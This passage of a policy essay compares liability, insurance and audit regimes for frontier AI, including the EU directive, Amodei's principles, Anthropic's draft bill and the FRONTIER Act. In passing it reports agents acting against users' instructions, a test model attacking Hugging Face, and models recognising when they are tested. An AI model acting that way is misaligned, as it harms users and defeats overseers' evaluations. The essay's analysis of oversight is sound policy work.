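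Shavell's figures support this position, because a low minimum standard did no harm as long as careless parties could still be sued. Keeping lawsuits available also lets Congress start with a weak regulator, because developers will still face the threat of being sued if the first federal tests of AI models catch very little.

Amodei would keep the ordinary negligence rule, but negligence is hard to prove when nobody fully understands why the model acted as it did. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. That doctrine lets a jury infer from the way a product failed that it was defective, without proof of the exact fault. If an AI agent stole someone's money, the victim might then not have to show what inside the model caused the theft.

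The main objection to holding developers liable is that a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any harm. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* compares the developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives people intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything people ever do with it, a risk no company could carry. The comparison is a good argument against liability for every misuse by customers, but a weaker one for agents that act against their users' instructions, or for the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the test itself.

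Some lawyers and policy writers would therefore protect developers from claims over users' misuse if the developers accept oversight by approved private bodies. This is a compliance defence, and the device studies suggest that it works only as well as the oversight does.

The EU has chosen stricter liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer owes damages for a defect even if it wasn't at fault. Meeting safety regulations is no defence unless the law required the defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

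Under the directive, a European patient harmed by the hospital's dosing error could sue whoever built the chatbot, possibly the hospital itself. The patient could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. If both were liable, the patient could collect the full amount from either. Each would then have a reason to ask what the other had tested, and the hospital might agree to share its notes with the developer.

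The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it. In most member states, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably use that defence often, since so much about their models is unknown.

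### Compulsory insurance

The insurance that Weil would require could pay victims and make developers more careful. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. If the law forbids training without insurance, developers who can't get it can't legally train their models.

Insurance can also make firms less careful. In the model of the firm and the regulator, a firm whose insurer pays the whole loss does no testing unless its premium depends on how much the firm tests. To set such a premium, the insurer would have to judge the testing, which would require many of the same scarce experts a regulator needs. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers generally do much less to make their customers careful than advocates of using insurance to promote safety suppose. Insurers also base prices on past claims,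 and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

American nuclear law has a useful variation, in which reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident at any reactor costs more, every owner pays up to about $158 million per reactor towards the rest, so each can lose money through another's carelessness. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to check on their rivals, which the White House accord does not. The developers might use it as an excuse to share commercial secrets or agree on prices, so antitrust officials would have to watch them. If a disaster used up the pool, victims could collect only what the responsible developer could pay. If the law capped liability, as nuclear law does, they would depend on Congress for anything more.

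### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed legislation would combine several of these arrangements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises the five principles:

| Principle | What a law would do |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment when a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with government power to block a release or an internal training run |
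| Embedded evaluators | Place outsiders with employee-like access inside each company, to check that safety practices work as described |
| Speed limit | Restrict how quickly AI can help build its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | Let a qualified agency block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards |

The first principle would cover a model that a company never plans to sell, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. The second and fifth would give a government agency the duty and power to act before anyone was hurt. Parekh describes these two together as close to a licence to train. A developer that had failed to take reasonable care would still answer in court for a model that had passed.

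An agency with that much power might block a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one after accepting the developer's own tests. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Capability thresholds are also hard to set because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Two weeks is enough time to run more tests, but probably not enough for an outside evaluator to design new ones. Anthropic can also drop the rule at any time.

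### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a considerably weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage.

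Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

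Outside evaluators would register with the department but could certify their own competence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would bar developers from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator would still have reason to please a developer that might hire it again. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Europe's notified bodies have the same incentive, although a government has at least checked their competence.

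The argument for the draft is that officials can abuse a power to block models. The administration had put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, and a court hearing would force it to give reasons. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's later essay goes much further than the draft on blocking models and on leaving states free to pass stronger rules.

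### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor could see unredacted records and would examine internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A flaw would then hurt the developer even if the auditor found it, and in the model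 of the firm and the regulator, that restores the firm's own effort.

The bill's section on auditing also requires a named person, the auditor's lead assessor, to sign each report and certify that it is accurate, leaves out nothing important and comes from an auditor without conflicts of interest. It doesn't require any executive of the developer to sign a similar statement, although the executive would usually know more than the assessor.

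An auditor that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but a reluctant Secretary could leave a dangerous model running.

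Ordinary violations of the auditing rules would cost a company up to $1 million a day. That maximum is more than a fifth of daily revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which earns about $4.6 million a day, but less than 1% for a company earning $50 billion a year.

The weakest part of the design is auditors' liability after a catastrophe. Auditors need some protection, since a small nonprofit can't insure itself against a billion-dollar claim and might refuse to do the work. But victims or their families could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had merely been careless would owe nothing, and one that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

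The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives auditors a real incentive to check carefully, but it also encourages them to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of. If only two or three auditors exist, the department may hesitate to revoke a licence.

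| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may audit | Evaluators that certify themselves | Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department | Agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Who may stop a model | A federal court | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A government agency |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly displaced | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Mostly kept |
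| Who answers if an audited model causes harm | Probably the developer, under ordinary injury law | The developer, under ordinary injury law; the auditor may lose its licence | The developer, if it was careless |

Whether injury claims would survive the FRONTIER Act depends on how courts read one clause. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in certain areas, including audits and the disclosure of catastrophic risks, but it would preserve "generally applicable laws". Ordinary negligence law should qualify, so an approved audit would not by itself defeat a negligence claim. Developers might still argue that a particular claim, such as one over a failure to disclose a risk, imposes a forbidden obligation. The 1976 medical device law left a similar uncertainty, and the Supreme Court did not settle how it applied to approved devices until 2008. Congress could avoid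 this uncertainty by stating in the bill that injury claims survive.

### Displacing state law too early

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend it to replace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law should unify differing state rules because they are costly and confusing.

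In June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined an OpenAI proposal to copy the state laws into federal law and then displace them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warned that if Congress displaces the state laws too early, they will be gone before the federal system can function. Congress can displace state law with one sentence of legislation, but the federal system needs tests, definitions and qualified assessors, many of which don't exist yet and could take years to build.

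OpenAI's proposal had a related weakness. Government evaluators would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore not stop any release, but the public might assume it had tested the model. Khan regards liability as the part of the proposal that would create consequences for breaking the other obligations, but notes that OpenAI stated it only as a general principle.

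The FRONTIER Act, which came a month later, has the problem Khan described. Its section overriding state laws contains no delay, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would then have a year to publish the safety frameworks the act requires. The largest developers would not have to hire an auditor until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor with room for a client. If the president signed the bill in July 2027 and the department licensed that auditor a year later, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules in July 2027. The federal framework rules would start in July 2028, and audits might not start until July 2029.

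Developers would probably keep their existing frameworks during the gap, since they have already written them and customers may expect them, but they would have no legal duty to follow them. Injury law would still apply, though it does little about disasters too large to pay for.

Congress has time to change this. The bill went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. It will lapse in January, when the current Congress ends and Democrats take control of both chambers (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A new version could keep each state rule in force until developers have to follow the federal rule that replaces it. Developers would face two sets of rules for a year or two, but the added burden would be modest because the federal framework rules resemble the state ones.
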